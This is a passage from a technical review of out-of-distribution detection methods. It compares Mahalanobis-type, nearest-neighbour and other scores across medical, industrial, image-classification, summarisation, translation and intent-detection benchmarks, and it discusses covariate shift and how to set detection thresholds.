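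Even on ICONIC-444, the score makes mistakes that no person would. With a ResNet-18 trained on the almond task, its FPR95 was 90.6% on wood pellets, 57.6% on cigarette butts and 93.4% on rye flakes, a near-OOD food. It detected almost every photograph from ImageNet and similar collections, with an AUROC of 99.99%, but those photographs are easy to recognise from low-level patterns alone because they lack the blue background.

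### Why the relative distance loses on medical and industrial images

The relative Mahalanobis distance uses at most K − 1 directions for K classes, as derived earlier, so it should have the most difficulty when a network has few classes. The table shows how many points of AUROC it gains or loses compared with the plain distance. It includes OpenMIBOOD's two other tasks, identifying surgical instruments in endoscopic video and recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans.

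| Training images | Classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 2 | −24.5 | −0.1 |
| Histology | 3 | −11.0 | −30.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | +5.6 | +2.5 |
| Endoscopy | 11 | −8.8 | −16.0 |
| ICONIC-444, average of four tasks | 7 to 324 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | +21.5 | +13.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | +20.6 | +13.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | +21.6 | +12.1 |

These results broadly fit the derivation. The relative distance performs worse in all three medical tasks, slightly better with ten classes, and much better with a hundred or more. In the histology network, it keeps only two feature directions, while a change of tissue or stain can alter the features in hundreds of others.

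The results depend on more than the number of classes, because CIFAR-10 and the endoscopy task have almost the same number but opposite results. The OOD images also differ between tasks. Medical images from another hospital or organ differ from the training images in lighting, colour and recording device, and few of these differences help to tell surgical instruments apart. The medical networks also started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet or on videos of human activities, so their features probably still respond to many things that aren't needed to separate a handful of classes, and the plain distance can use this information.

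The remaining directions are less useful when classes overlap. If two classes lie eight standard deviations apart, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation, and OOD inputs scatter around the midpoint with the same spread as a class, the relative distance has an AUROC of about 99%. If the classes are only two standard deviations apart, the AUROC falls to about 62%, because many familiar inputs also lie near the midpoint. Even the best classifier would then label only 84% of familiar inputs correctly. The histology network's F1 score, an accuracy measure that allows for uneven class sizes, is similar at 81.9%.

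In the endoscopy task, the relative distance and the softmax baseline are both below chance on the far-OOD sets, with AUROCs of 35.5% and 32.5%, so unfamiliar images usually score as more normal than familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found one reason in images of robotic surgery. The network often labels the unfamiliar instruments as graspers, with an average probability of 94.0%, compared with 79.1% for its "grasper" predictions on familiar images. Both scores depend on the features that separate the classes, so neither corrects for this mistake. The nearest-neighbour score is also below chance on the far-OOD sets, at 37.8%, and the plain Mahalanobis distance is barely above chance, at 51.5%.

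The relative distance can sometimes detect out-of-distribution images using only one or two directions. On the brain scans, only one direction separates the two classes, yet the relative distance detected MRI scans of the heart and abdomen with an AUROC of 99.9%, evidently because these images lie far out along that direction. It did much worse on scans of brains with strokes or tumours and on CT scans in place of MRI, with an AUROC of 71.7%, compared with 96.2% for the plain distance.

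The evidence from ICONIC-444 is weaker because the far-OOD difference is only 3 points, while each score has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Much of this variation presumably reflects differences between tasks and networks that affect both scores alike, so the difference could still be consistent across them. As the derivation would suggest, the relative distance scores slightly higher when the unfamiliar objects are other foods and lower when they are glass, stones or other non-foods.

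OpenOOD's large differences also reflect the weakness of the plain distance as much as the strength of the relative one. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the plain distance scores more than 20 points below the softmax baseline, while the relative distance roughly matches it. The order can reverse even for the same network design. With Müller and Hein's ResNet-50, the plain distance did much better than the relative one on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues observe that the relative distance works much better with transformers than with ResNets, which also fits the derivation.

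### What the multi-layer distance detects

The multi-layer distance is by far the best score in the histology task, with 91.8% on near-OOD and 100% on far-OOD images. It also reaches an AUROC of 99.2% when separating the training images from patches of the same tumour type recorded with other scanners, which differ only by covariate shift. However, it is worse than chance on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

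Gutbrod and colleagues compared two groups of near-OOD patches to find out which differences affect the score. One group came from the same scanner and institution as the training images but showed a different human tumour. The other came from a different species, scanner and institution. The multi-layer distance separated the second group almost perfectly but did much worse on the first. They conclude that its success depends heavily on covariate shift, which alters edges and colours and so affects the early layers.

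The score also benefits from fitting its layer weights on a validation set that contains OOD images, so the weights can favor the layers that reveal the scanners and stains in this benchmark. A hospital without such images cannot count on the same result.

In the endoscopy task, the covariate shift is surgical smoke, and the multi-layer distance reaches only 65.1%. The smoke is often thin and far from the instruments. A network trained to identify instruments probably responds little to the rest of the image, so even its early layers contain less evidence of smoke than of a new scanner.

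The 99.2% on patches from other scanners could be a success or a failure, depending on what the detector is for. Zhang and colleagues follow the usual convention and count such images as in-distribution. When they added corrupted and restyled photographs to ImageNet-1K's ID test images, the near-OOD AUROC of most scores fell by more than 10 points. The softmax baseline dropped from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images.

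Gutbrod and colleagues object that this mixes the question of whether the detector works with the question of whether the classifier generalises. They argue that medical training data is often too scarce for a classifier to cope with a new scanner, and that a warning is useful in those cases. They also count CT scans as near-OOD for a network trained on MRI scans of the same people because, although the CT scans technically keep their labels, the network's predictions for them are unlikely to be reliable.

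The classifier's accuracy on the shifted images is a practical basis for deciding whether to reject them. If accuracy stays high, rejecting every patch from a new scanner only creates work. The multi-layer distance would probably be a poor choice in that case, because it scores patches from other scanners as at least as unusual as those with other tumours (99.2% against 91.8%).

### Training and label quality change the order too

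The best score for a given network architecture can depend on how the network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues compared two versions of ConvNeXt-P, a small convolutional network, on the almond task, one trained from scratch and the other starting from ImageNet weights. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC.

| Score | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 73.1 / 74.6 | 87.7 / 89.4 |
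| Nearest neighbour | 83.8 / 88.3 | 90.6 / 92.9 |
| ViM | 62.2 / 61.8 | 93.2 / 94.2 |
| Gram-matrix score | 91.4 / 94.8 | 93.6 / 94.1 |

ViM is the worst of the four scores without pre-training, but practically level with the Gram-matrix score after it. On a larger pre-trained ConvNeXt, ViM is the best in both groups, but on a small pre-trained vision transformer it is again well behind the Gram-matrix score, with 84.7% against 93.4% on near-OOD images.

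Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for patterns in such changes. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four small image collections, using three training methods. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images, measured in CLIP's feature space. They used rank tests to find groups of scores whose differences from the best one could be due to chance.

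For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near-OOD images. Scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the OOD images became more distant. For fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading scores measured how well a few principal directions can reconstruct the feature vector, which is the idea behind the residual score. These rankings also count misclassified familiar images as failures, so they are not directly comparable with rankings by AUROC.

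The rankings also depended on how far each network had progressed towards neural collapse. Scores that use class means or decision boundaries did better with strong collapse, and scores that use gradients or the shape of the feature distribution did better with weak collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measures of collapse, computed from training images alone, to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. They fitted the predictor on one type of convolutional network and tested it on ResNet-18, where its gap to the best possible score was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the best fixed choice.

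This figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the user picks the best score on the shortlist. Identifying that score still requires OOD images, and a longer shortlist can only make the result look better. The approach can still reduce a long list of candidates to a few worth testing.

Wrong labels in the training data affect all scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used versions of CIFAR-10 that crowd workers had relabelled, with error rates between 9% and 40%. Even at 9%, the median AUROC across all networks and scores fell by more than 5 points. The next table shows the AUROC on the best network for each score.

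| Score | Correct labels | 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-matrix score | 94.5 | 88.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1 | 86.7 |
| ViM | 95.7 | 86.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6 | 86.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 92.9 | 84.0 |
| Softmax baseline | 91.3 | 82.5 |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues traced much of the decline to familiar images that the network misclassifies. The softmax baseline separates correctly classified images from OOD images well, but its median AUROC for misclassified images is about 50%. An accurate classifier makes too few mistakes for this to matter, so a benchmark that uses one can hide a weakness that appears on harder classification tasks. Only the Gram-matrix score, ViM and the two versions of the plain Mahalanobis distance had a median of at least 60% on misclassified images.

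Correcting the labels before fitting the detector makes less difference than one might expect. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances worked better with class means and covariances from the large, mislabelled training set than with those from a small, correctly labelled set. The Gram-matrix score did slightly better with the small set, perhaps because a few mislabelled images are enough to widen its ranges.

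### Summarisation and translation

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* tests its version of the relative distance, which needs no classes, on two transformers, one that summarises news articles and one that translates English into French. Each has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The feature vector for an input is the average of the encoder's final vectors over all words or word pieces. The decoder's final vectors give a second feature vector, for the output.

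The summariser was trained on BBC articles. Its training Gaussian was fitted on 10,000 of these articles, and its background Gaussian on 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages. The translator was trained on WMT15, a standard research collection. Its two Gaussians were fitted on 100,000 examples each, and the background examples were sentence pairs from the web.

The baseline is perplexity, which is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to its own output. It is similar to the softmax baseline, which uses the probability of the predicted class. The table gives AUROC in percent.

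| Task and OOD text | Perplexity | MD, input | RMD, input | MD, output | RMD, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4 | 65.1 | 82.8 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Summaries: 38 other news publishers | 66.5 | 79.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Summaries: Reddit stories | 90.9 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Summaries: chat dialogues | 85.1 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Translation: law | 39.2 | 51.1 | 38.9 | 48.2 | 35.5 |
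| Translation: medicine | 36.3 | 70.4 | 84.0 | 78.4 | 84.5 |
| Translation: software and IT | 34.3 | 82.8 | 95.9 | 90.0 | 95.1 |
| Translation: Reddit comments | 63.3 | 66.8 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 92.2 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance beats plain Mahalanobis distance on every dataset except legal text, and perplexity is often worse than chance. On near-OOD data, which is news from other publishers, the model's output is more useful for detection than its input, probably because failed summaries look very different from good ones. For some CNN articles, for example, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

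On legal text, the relative distance falls below chance, which means this text scores as more typical of the training data than the in-distribution test sentences do. Of all the test sets, legal text shares the most single words with the training data (48.8%). It may not really be out-of-distribution for this translator, although its source and subject differ from those of the training data.

The blind spot derived for image classifiers does not apply directly to this version, because a background fitted to other texts can be narrower than the training Gaussian, whereas with classes the background is at least as wide as the class Gaussians in every direction. Suppose the training texts have a variance of 4 in some direction, the background texts have a variance of 1, and both have a mean of 0. For a text at 10, this direction adds 100/4 = 25 to the distance from the training texts and 100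 to the distance from the background, so the relative distance changes by −75. The farther out a text lies in this direction, the more normal it looks. A broad background makes this less likely. Replacing the translator's background with sentences from C4 hardly changed the results.

Another option is to train a simple classifier to tell training texts from background texts. With input features, this raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 82.8% to 99.7%. But the classifier gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts similar scores, whereas the relative distance scores for other news fell between those for BBC articles and dialogues. This makes the relative distance more useful if a system should still summarise articles from an unfamiliar newspaper but refuse a chat transcript.

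### Detecting unknown requests from a few examples

A chatbot has to recognise when a request matches none of the intents it supports. Companies often give it only a handful of example requests per intent, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) examined this case in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, using RoBERTa, a pre-trained text transformer with 768 features.

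They first checked whether the features or the covariance matrix caused the problem. On the ROSTD dataset, they fine-tuned the network on five examples per intent, 60 in total. With a covariance matrix computed from the same 60 examples, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 85.0%. With a matrix computed from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9% with the same network, close to the 99.8% of a network fine-tuned on all the data. The features were therefore good enough, and most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

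Sixty examples vary in at most 59 of the 768 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives zero weight to every direction without variation. A request can therefore differ greatly from all the training examples in the other 709 directions without affecting its distance.

Shrinkage restores these directions by giving each a small positive variance. Talur and colleagues used a fixed shrinkage of 10% and repeated each test 20 times with different examples. The table gives AUROC in percent for five examples per intent.

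| Dataset | Examples in total | MD, pseudoinverse | MD, shrinkage | Energy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 |

The correction helps most when there are few examples. It adds 23.5 points with 15 examples and 0.5 points with 750. On CLINC150 with ten examples per intent (1,500 in total), the uncorrected distance does just as well as the corrected one.

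The corrected distance beats the energy score by much less, at most 1.5 points, and results on the three smaller datasets vary by about 3 points or more depending on which examples are sampled. Shrinkage thus corrects the Mahalanobis distance, but there is little reason to prefer the corrected distance to a simpler score. Talur and colleagues did not test the relative distance, whose two covariance matrices make shrinkage harder to apply.

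## When the features themselves are the problem

In Talur and colleagues' tests, the network's features separated supported requests from unsupported ones well, and only the covariance estimate was poor. Poor features are harder to fix. If a network gives an unfamiliar input the same feature vector as a familiar one, any formula applied to that vector gives both inputs the same score, so changing the distance does not help.

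Li and colleagues argue that classifier training does not discourage such overlaps. It favors features that separate the known classes, and a feature that would reveal some other kind of object is favored only if it also helps with that task. They therefore consider it a mistake in principle to detect OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID data, whichever score is used. Their experiments distinguish two causes of failure. The features may not separate ID from OOD inputs at all, or the ones that do may be mixed with many irrelevant ones.

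### Indistinguishable features

In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', presumably because the task didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes the two.

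Training on only three classes is an extreme case. A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes has to tell cats from dogs, but with any set of classes, there are some distinctions the network doesn't need to learn.

To measure the problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. For each OOD set, they used the true labels to train a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD feature vectors, then tested it on other images. A real detector has no such labels, so the result estimates the best performance any feature-based score could achieve. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from the ID data.

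Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built the hardest of these sets in *ImageNet-OOD*. It contains 31,807 photographs from 637 classes of ImageNet's larger parent collection. They checked the photographs by hand to exclude anything in an ImageNet-1K class. Because both collections were built in the same way, the images differ from the training data almost only in their classes.

However, an OOD score can exceed the linear classifier's AUROC. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the OOD groups lie on both sides of the two known classes, so a linear classifier would do no better than chance, but the relative distance separated the groups perfectly.

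Deliberately altered inputs can also defeat existing OOD detectors, as Zhang and colleagues warn.

### Irrelevant features

To measure the second cause, Li and colleagues looked for the directions in which the ID and OOD features together vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This selection again uses OOD examples that a real detector would lack. If M is the AUROC of the ordinary distance, S the AUROC with the selected directions and L the AUROC of the linear classifier, the total error splits into three parts:

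100% − M = (S − M) + (100% − L) + (L − S)

The first part measures the harm from irrelevant features, the second measures the overlap, and the third is whatever remains.

Selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the vision transformers, S came close to L, so irrelevant features accounted for almost all of the error that a better distance could have removed.

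The useful directions also depend on the OOD set. For the smaller vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A user therefore cannot choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

Modeling the ID features more accurately does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. As the fit to the ID features worsened, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily, probably because the identity matrix does not magnify small, irrelevant deviations in low-variance directions.

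The relative distance and ViM are both meant to weight directions better using only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, they did better than the plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but about the same or worse for the vision transformers. The distance with selected directions beat both on every network. The relative distance's results on the transformers fit the earlier derivation, because these transformers have fewer features than classes, so the class means can differ in every direction and the subtraction removes little.

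Zhang and colleagues' observation that the relative distance works better on transformers than on ResNets does not contradict this. They compared one score across networks, while Li and colleagues compared several scores on the same network.

### What larger models change

Still, feature-based scores do work on many pairs of datasets. Ren and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformer, for example, had an AUROC of 94.4% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. A network pre-trained on a large, varied dataset also has features that its current task does not need, and these may reveal unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues accept that such pre-training generally helps.

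Zhang and colleagues found the same with DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. A DINOv2 network with a newly trained classification layer did better than an ordinary vision transformer of the same size in every OOD comparison.

Li and colleagues tested this reply on 12 networks, up to the largest version of DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax baseline had an FPR95 of 77.4% with ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2. With the largest logit as the score, the FPR95 was 80.4% for ResNet-50 and 44.8% for the largest DINOv2. This is a considerable improvement, but the largest network still accepts almost half of the unfamiliar images.

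Both causes of failure remain in this network. The linear classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%. All six practical scores, including the plain and relative distances and ViM, did worse than the linear classifier, and selecting the right directions would have closed much of the gap between the best of them and the classifier. Pre-training thus adds missing features, but without OOD examples it is still unclear which features to use.

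Some of the apparent benefit also comes from having seen the test classes during pre-training. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among those pre-trained on ImageNet's parent collection, which contains the classes that make up ImageNet-OOD. The accuracy of these networks hardly differed from that of other good networks. The same jump should not be expected in a product that encounters objects from classes absent from its pre-training data.

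Another remedy is to train the classifier with an additional class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. It assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more than they resemble the examples. The remedy therefore depends on having examples that resemble the inputs the classifier will receive.

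These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Li and colleagues draw. A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing, as long as it detects most of the unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice. But ID data alone cannot show which ones it will miss.

### Networks trained on one kind of image

Missing features should be most common when all the training images are of one kind, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues illustrate why with a linear model. Each input is

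x = y a + s

where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is everything unrelated to the class. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Responding to inputs at right angles to a increases the penalty without reducing the error, so the best solution ignores those directions. An unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in those directions then gets nearly the same features as a familiar one.

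Yang and colleagues then derive a bound for deep networks. They divide each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace, the few directions that separate the classes and hold most of the variance, and a remainder z⊥ outside it. The bound needs three conditions:

- For ID inputs, the average of |z⊥|² is at most τ², a small number.
- The same limit holds for OOD inputs.
- Inside the class subspace, OOD features differ from ID features by at most a small amount ε.

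The nearest-neighbour scores of the two groups then satisfy

W₁ ≤ ε + 4τ²

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores of one group would have to change to match those of the other. The second term properly applies to squared distances. For ordinary distances, the steps of the proof give a term proportional to τ, which is larger when τ is small, but both vanish as the remainder does.

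For the Mahalanobis distance, the result depends on λ, the constant that engineers add to every variance. The remainder z⊥ adds at most |z⊥ − μ⊥|²/λ to the distance, where μ⊥ is the corresponding part of the class mean. If |z⊥ − μ⊥|² is 0.0001, this bound is 0.01 when λ = 0.01 and 100 when λ = 0.000001. So the conclusion that every distance score fails on such features also requires that λ is not too small.

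AUROC can be high even when W₁ is small, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all ID scores lie between 0.009 and 0.011 and all OOD scores between 0.019 and 0.021, W₁ is only about 0.01, but the AUROC is 100%. The bound shows failure only if the difference between ID and OOD scores is also small compared with the scores' normal variation.

Yang and colleagues note that their result is uninformative when OOD inputs differ strongly inside the class subspace, and they do not claim that no score could recover the signal. The bound also covers only one layer's features, so it does not rule out scores that use earlier layers, such as the Gram-matrix score.

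They tested the theory on ResNet-50 networks for eight kinds of images. To measure how many directions a network uses, they computed the effective rank:

r = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of the total variance in direction j. If the variance is spread equally over five directions, for example, r = 5.

The next table gives the effective rank and the FPR95 on far-OOD images, which include house numbers, scenes and chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues count OOD as positive, so here FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

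| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | FPR95, energy | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 70.7% | 12.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 79.2% | 3.7% |
| Satellite photographs | 7 | 8.1 | 50.1% | 13.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 62.9% | 52.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 34.1% | 30.2% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 35.0% | 14.5% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 70.6% | 46.5% |

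The networks have 2,048 features, but for the first six datasets the effective rank is close to the number of classes. This confirms the first condition of the theory. But meeting this condition does not make the Mahalanobis distance fail, because its FPR95 is below 14% on four of these six datasets.

The second condition explains why. In 28 of the 30 train-test splits for these datasets, OOD images had a larger remainder outside the class subspace than ID images. The Mahalanobis distance can magnify this difference, but the energy score cannot, because the classification layer hardly responds to directions outside that subspace. On kidney tissue, the energy score's FPR95 is more than 20 times that of the Mahalanobis distance.

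A high effective rank does not guarantee a good result either. The rock network has the most varied features but the second-worst Mahalanobis result. It has 1,245 training images for 2,048 features, so its covariance matrix cannot be inverted without a correction. The poor result may therefore come from the covariance estimate rather than the features.

### Teacher-guided training

Yang and colleagues propose to restore the missing features during training, with the help of a second network that has seen many kinds of images. The method, teacher-guided training, has four steps:

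1. Run the training images through a small DINOv2 network, the teacher, without changing its weights.
2. Subtract the overall mean from each teacher vector and remove the part that lies along the directions separating the class means. The remainder u mostly describes style, texture and other variation within classes.
3. Train the classifier with an extra small network h that predicts u from the classifier's features z. The loss is the usual classification loss plus 1 − cos(h(z), u), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the prediction and the target.
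4. Discard the teacher and h, and compute any OOD score from the classifier as usual.

The finished classifier runs as fast as before, but the method is not post-hoc because it requires training the network again.

The table shows the average FPR95 over the eight datasets for ResNet-50. Near-OOD images belong to classes that the researchers held out from the same dataset.

| Score | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, guided | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, guided |
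|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |

All four scores improve in both tests. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Yang and colleagues' results for individual datasets do not match these averages. For the Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD images, the individual results average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, an improvement of 7 points instead of almost 12. The FPR95 fell on six datasets, for example from 13.7% to 1.8% on satellite photographs, and rose slightly on the yoga pose and waste datasets. Classification accuracy improved on five datasets but fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

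With the unchanged DINOv2 teacher, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of only 1.1% on far-OOD images but 81.2% on near-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network on each dataset, the FPR95 was 22.3% on far-OOD images and 68.3% on near-OOD images. Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting new classes (near-OOD) but much worse at detecting new kinds of images (far-OOD).

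Guided training helped this fine-tuned DINOv2 network much less than it helped the ResNet. It lowered far-OOD FPR95 by less than one point, probably because the network already had the same pre-training as the teacher.

A system that can run two networks could use the unchanged DINOv2 network to detect far-OOD images and the classifier for the rest. But neither approach solves near-OOD detection. Even after guided training, catching 95% of images from new classes means flagging well over half of the familiar images.

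### When a harmless change raises the alarm

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag a familiar object as OOD because its appearance has changed. Full-spectrum detection tests for this by counting images under covariate shift as ID. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced this setting because earlier tests either excluded these images or counted them as OOD, although a good classifier should recognise them.

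In OpenOOD's version, the additional ID images come from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. The 10,000 images from ImageNet-C cover 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As reported earlier, adding these images lowers the near-OOD AUROC of most scores by more than 10 points.

The training method MOS, which sorts classes into groups before choosing among them, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues got the best near-OOD result, 69.7%, with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. They used it on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image. Without AugMix, SHE reached 61.2%.

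Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested each kind of shift separately. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks, always with ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar images.

| Images counted as ID | Softmax | Energy | ViM | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 64.8% | 59.3% |
| Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 55.5% | 51.5% | 46.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
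| Other styles (ImageNet-R) | 48.0% | 38.9% | 35.9% | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| Sketches | 46.4% | 39.9% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 26.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance scores a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one in about 69% of pairs. The softmax baseline is the least affected by every kind of shift, but it still scores the unknown object as more unusual in fewer than half of pairs when the known objects are sketches or in other styles. This test did not include the relative distance, which should react less than the plain one to changes that move features only in directions all classes share.

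A small change to an image can greatly change its out-of-distribution score. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a correctly classified photograph of an ostrich, and the network remained 98% confident. ViM scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the enlarged one as more familiar than only 61.6%.

Part of this sensitivity is present before the network learns anything. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also computed scores from five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. No image is familiar to an untrained network, so the AUROC should be about 50%. That held for ImageNet-OOD, but heavily blurred images scored as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy images as less unusual.

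Other kinds of data and models have the same problem. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images, found that detectors often misclassify shifted ID images as OOD. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models trained on images paired with text. Their AUROC was more than 20% lower when the ID images came from ImageNet-C instead of ordinary ImageNet. Models adapted with a few labelled examples were especially sensitive to changes of style.

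### Whether to flag shifted images

Researchers disagree about whether these alarms are errors. Zhang and colleagues count them as errors because a person would still recognise the object. They also point out that systems usually withhold the label of a flagged image, so a sensitive detector discards many correct answers.

Li and colleagues add that engineers design networks and training methods to give the same prediction despite such changes, so the predictions are poorly suited to detecting those changes. Making a detector more sensitive can also harm the classifier. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with Outlier Exposure, its accuracy on images under covariate shift fell by more than 10 points.

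In medicine and driving, however, the detector's purpose may be to warn about changed conditions. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes changes in image quality, scanning procedure and patient group among the shifts to detect, partly because the flagged images can help improve the model later. Gutbrod and colleagues take a similar view of new scanners.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats fog and rain as conditions that a car's monitoring system should detect. GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, detected fog with an AUROC of 98%. The nearest-neighbour score and another existing detector reached only 50% to 68% on unexpected obstacles in the road. A detector that works well for weather may be nearly useless for unknown objects, and a test that combines the two could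 hide this.

Failure detection can settle individual cases by counting an image as normal if the classifier labels it correctly and as abnormal otherwise, whatever the cause. This matters in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, where the classifier's accuracy is only 54.4% on all the images counted as ID, compared with 76.2% on ordinary ones. Flagging a misclassified ID image is an error under the full-spectrum rule but a success under failure detection.

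Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the softmax baseline was the best of nine scores at failure detection in every test. With corrupted images and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 80.8%, compared with 57.1% for the Mahalanobis distance.

The choice of rule can even reverse the ranking of two scores on ordinary images. Using the largest logit instead of the softmax probability raised the AUROC for detecting new classes from 79.8% to 80.5%, but lowered it for failure detection from 86.9% to 84.1%. The gain on new classes came from scoring misclassified familiar images as more normal, not from scoring new classes as more unusual, so the detector became worse at preventing mistakes.

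## Setting a threshold and checking a detector before use

AUROC evaluates a score across all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. That threshold determines how many ID inputs the detector rejects by mistake, and engineers can set this rate with ID data alone. Measuring how many OOD inputs the detector catches requires OOD data, and the result holds only for inputs like those tested.

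### From scores to decisions

1. Set aside ID inputs that play no part in training the network, fitting the score or reporting results.
2. Choose the share of ID inputs to accept, such as 99%. The rest, α = 1%, is the target false-alarm rate.
3. Compute the scores of the N held-out inputs and sort them from most normal to most unusual.
4. Use the score at rank (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
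5. Flag every new input with a higher score.
6. Measure the false-alarm rate on a further set of ID inputs, overall and for each class and recording device. A rate of 1% overall can hide a rate of 10% for a rare class.

The rule in step 4 comes from conformal prediction, a method for deriving error rates from held-out data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this method to set an OOD threshold. The method assumes that the held-out inputs and the future ID inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. A thousand frames from one video are not independent, and images from a scanner that the hospital is about to replace do not come from the same distribution as future images.

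The threshold should come from held-out images rather than training images. In the original Gram-matrix score, the training images define the ranges, so every correctly processed training image has a deviation of zero. A threshold based on them would be zero, and it would reject any new image with even one value outside its range. The score also needs ID images to compute its layer means, and these should be separate from the images used to set the threshold.

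Tied scores can also prevent a threshold from accepting exactly 95% of familiar images. If 97% of them score exactly zero, any threshold accepts or rejects all of those together. DEEL adds a little random noise to such scores before computing AUROC and FPR95. The noise prevents software errors but does not help distinguish the tied images.

### How precise the threshold is

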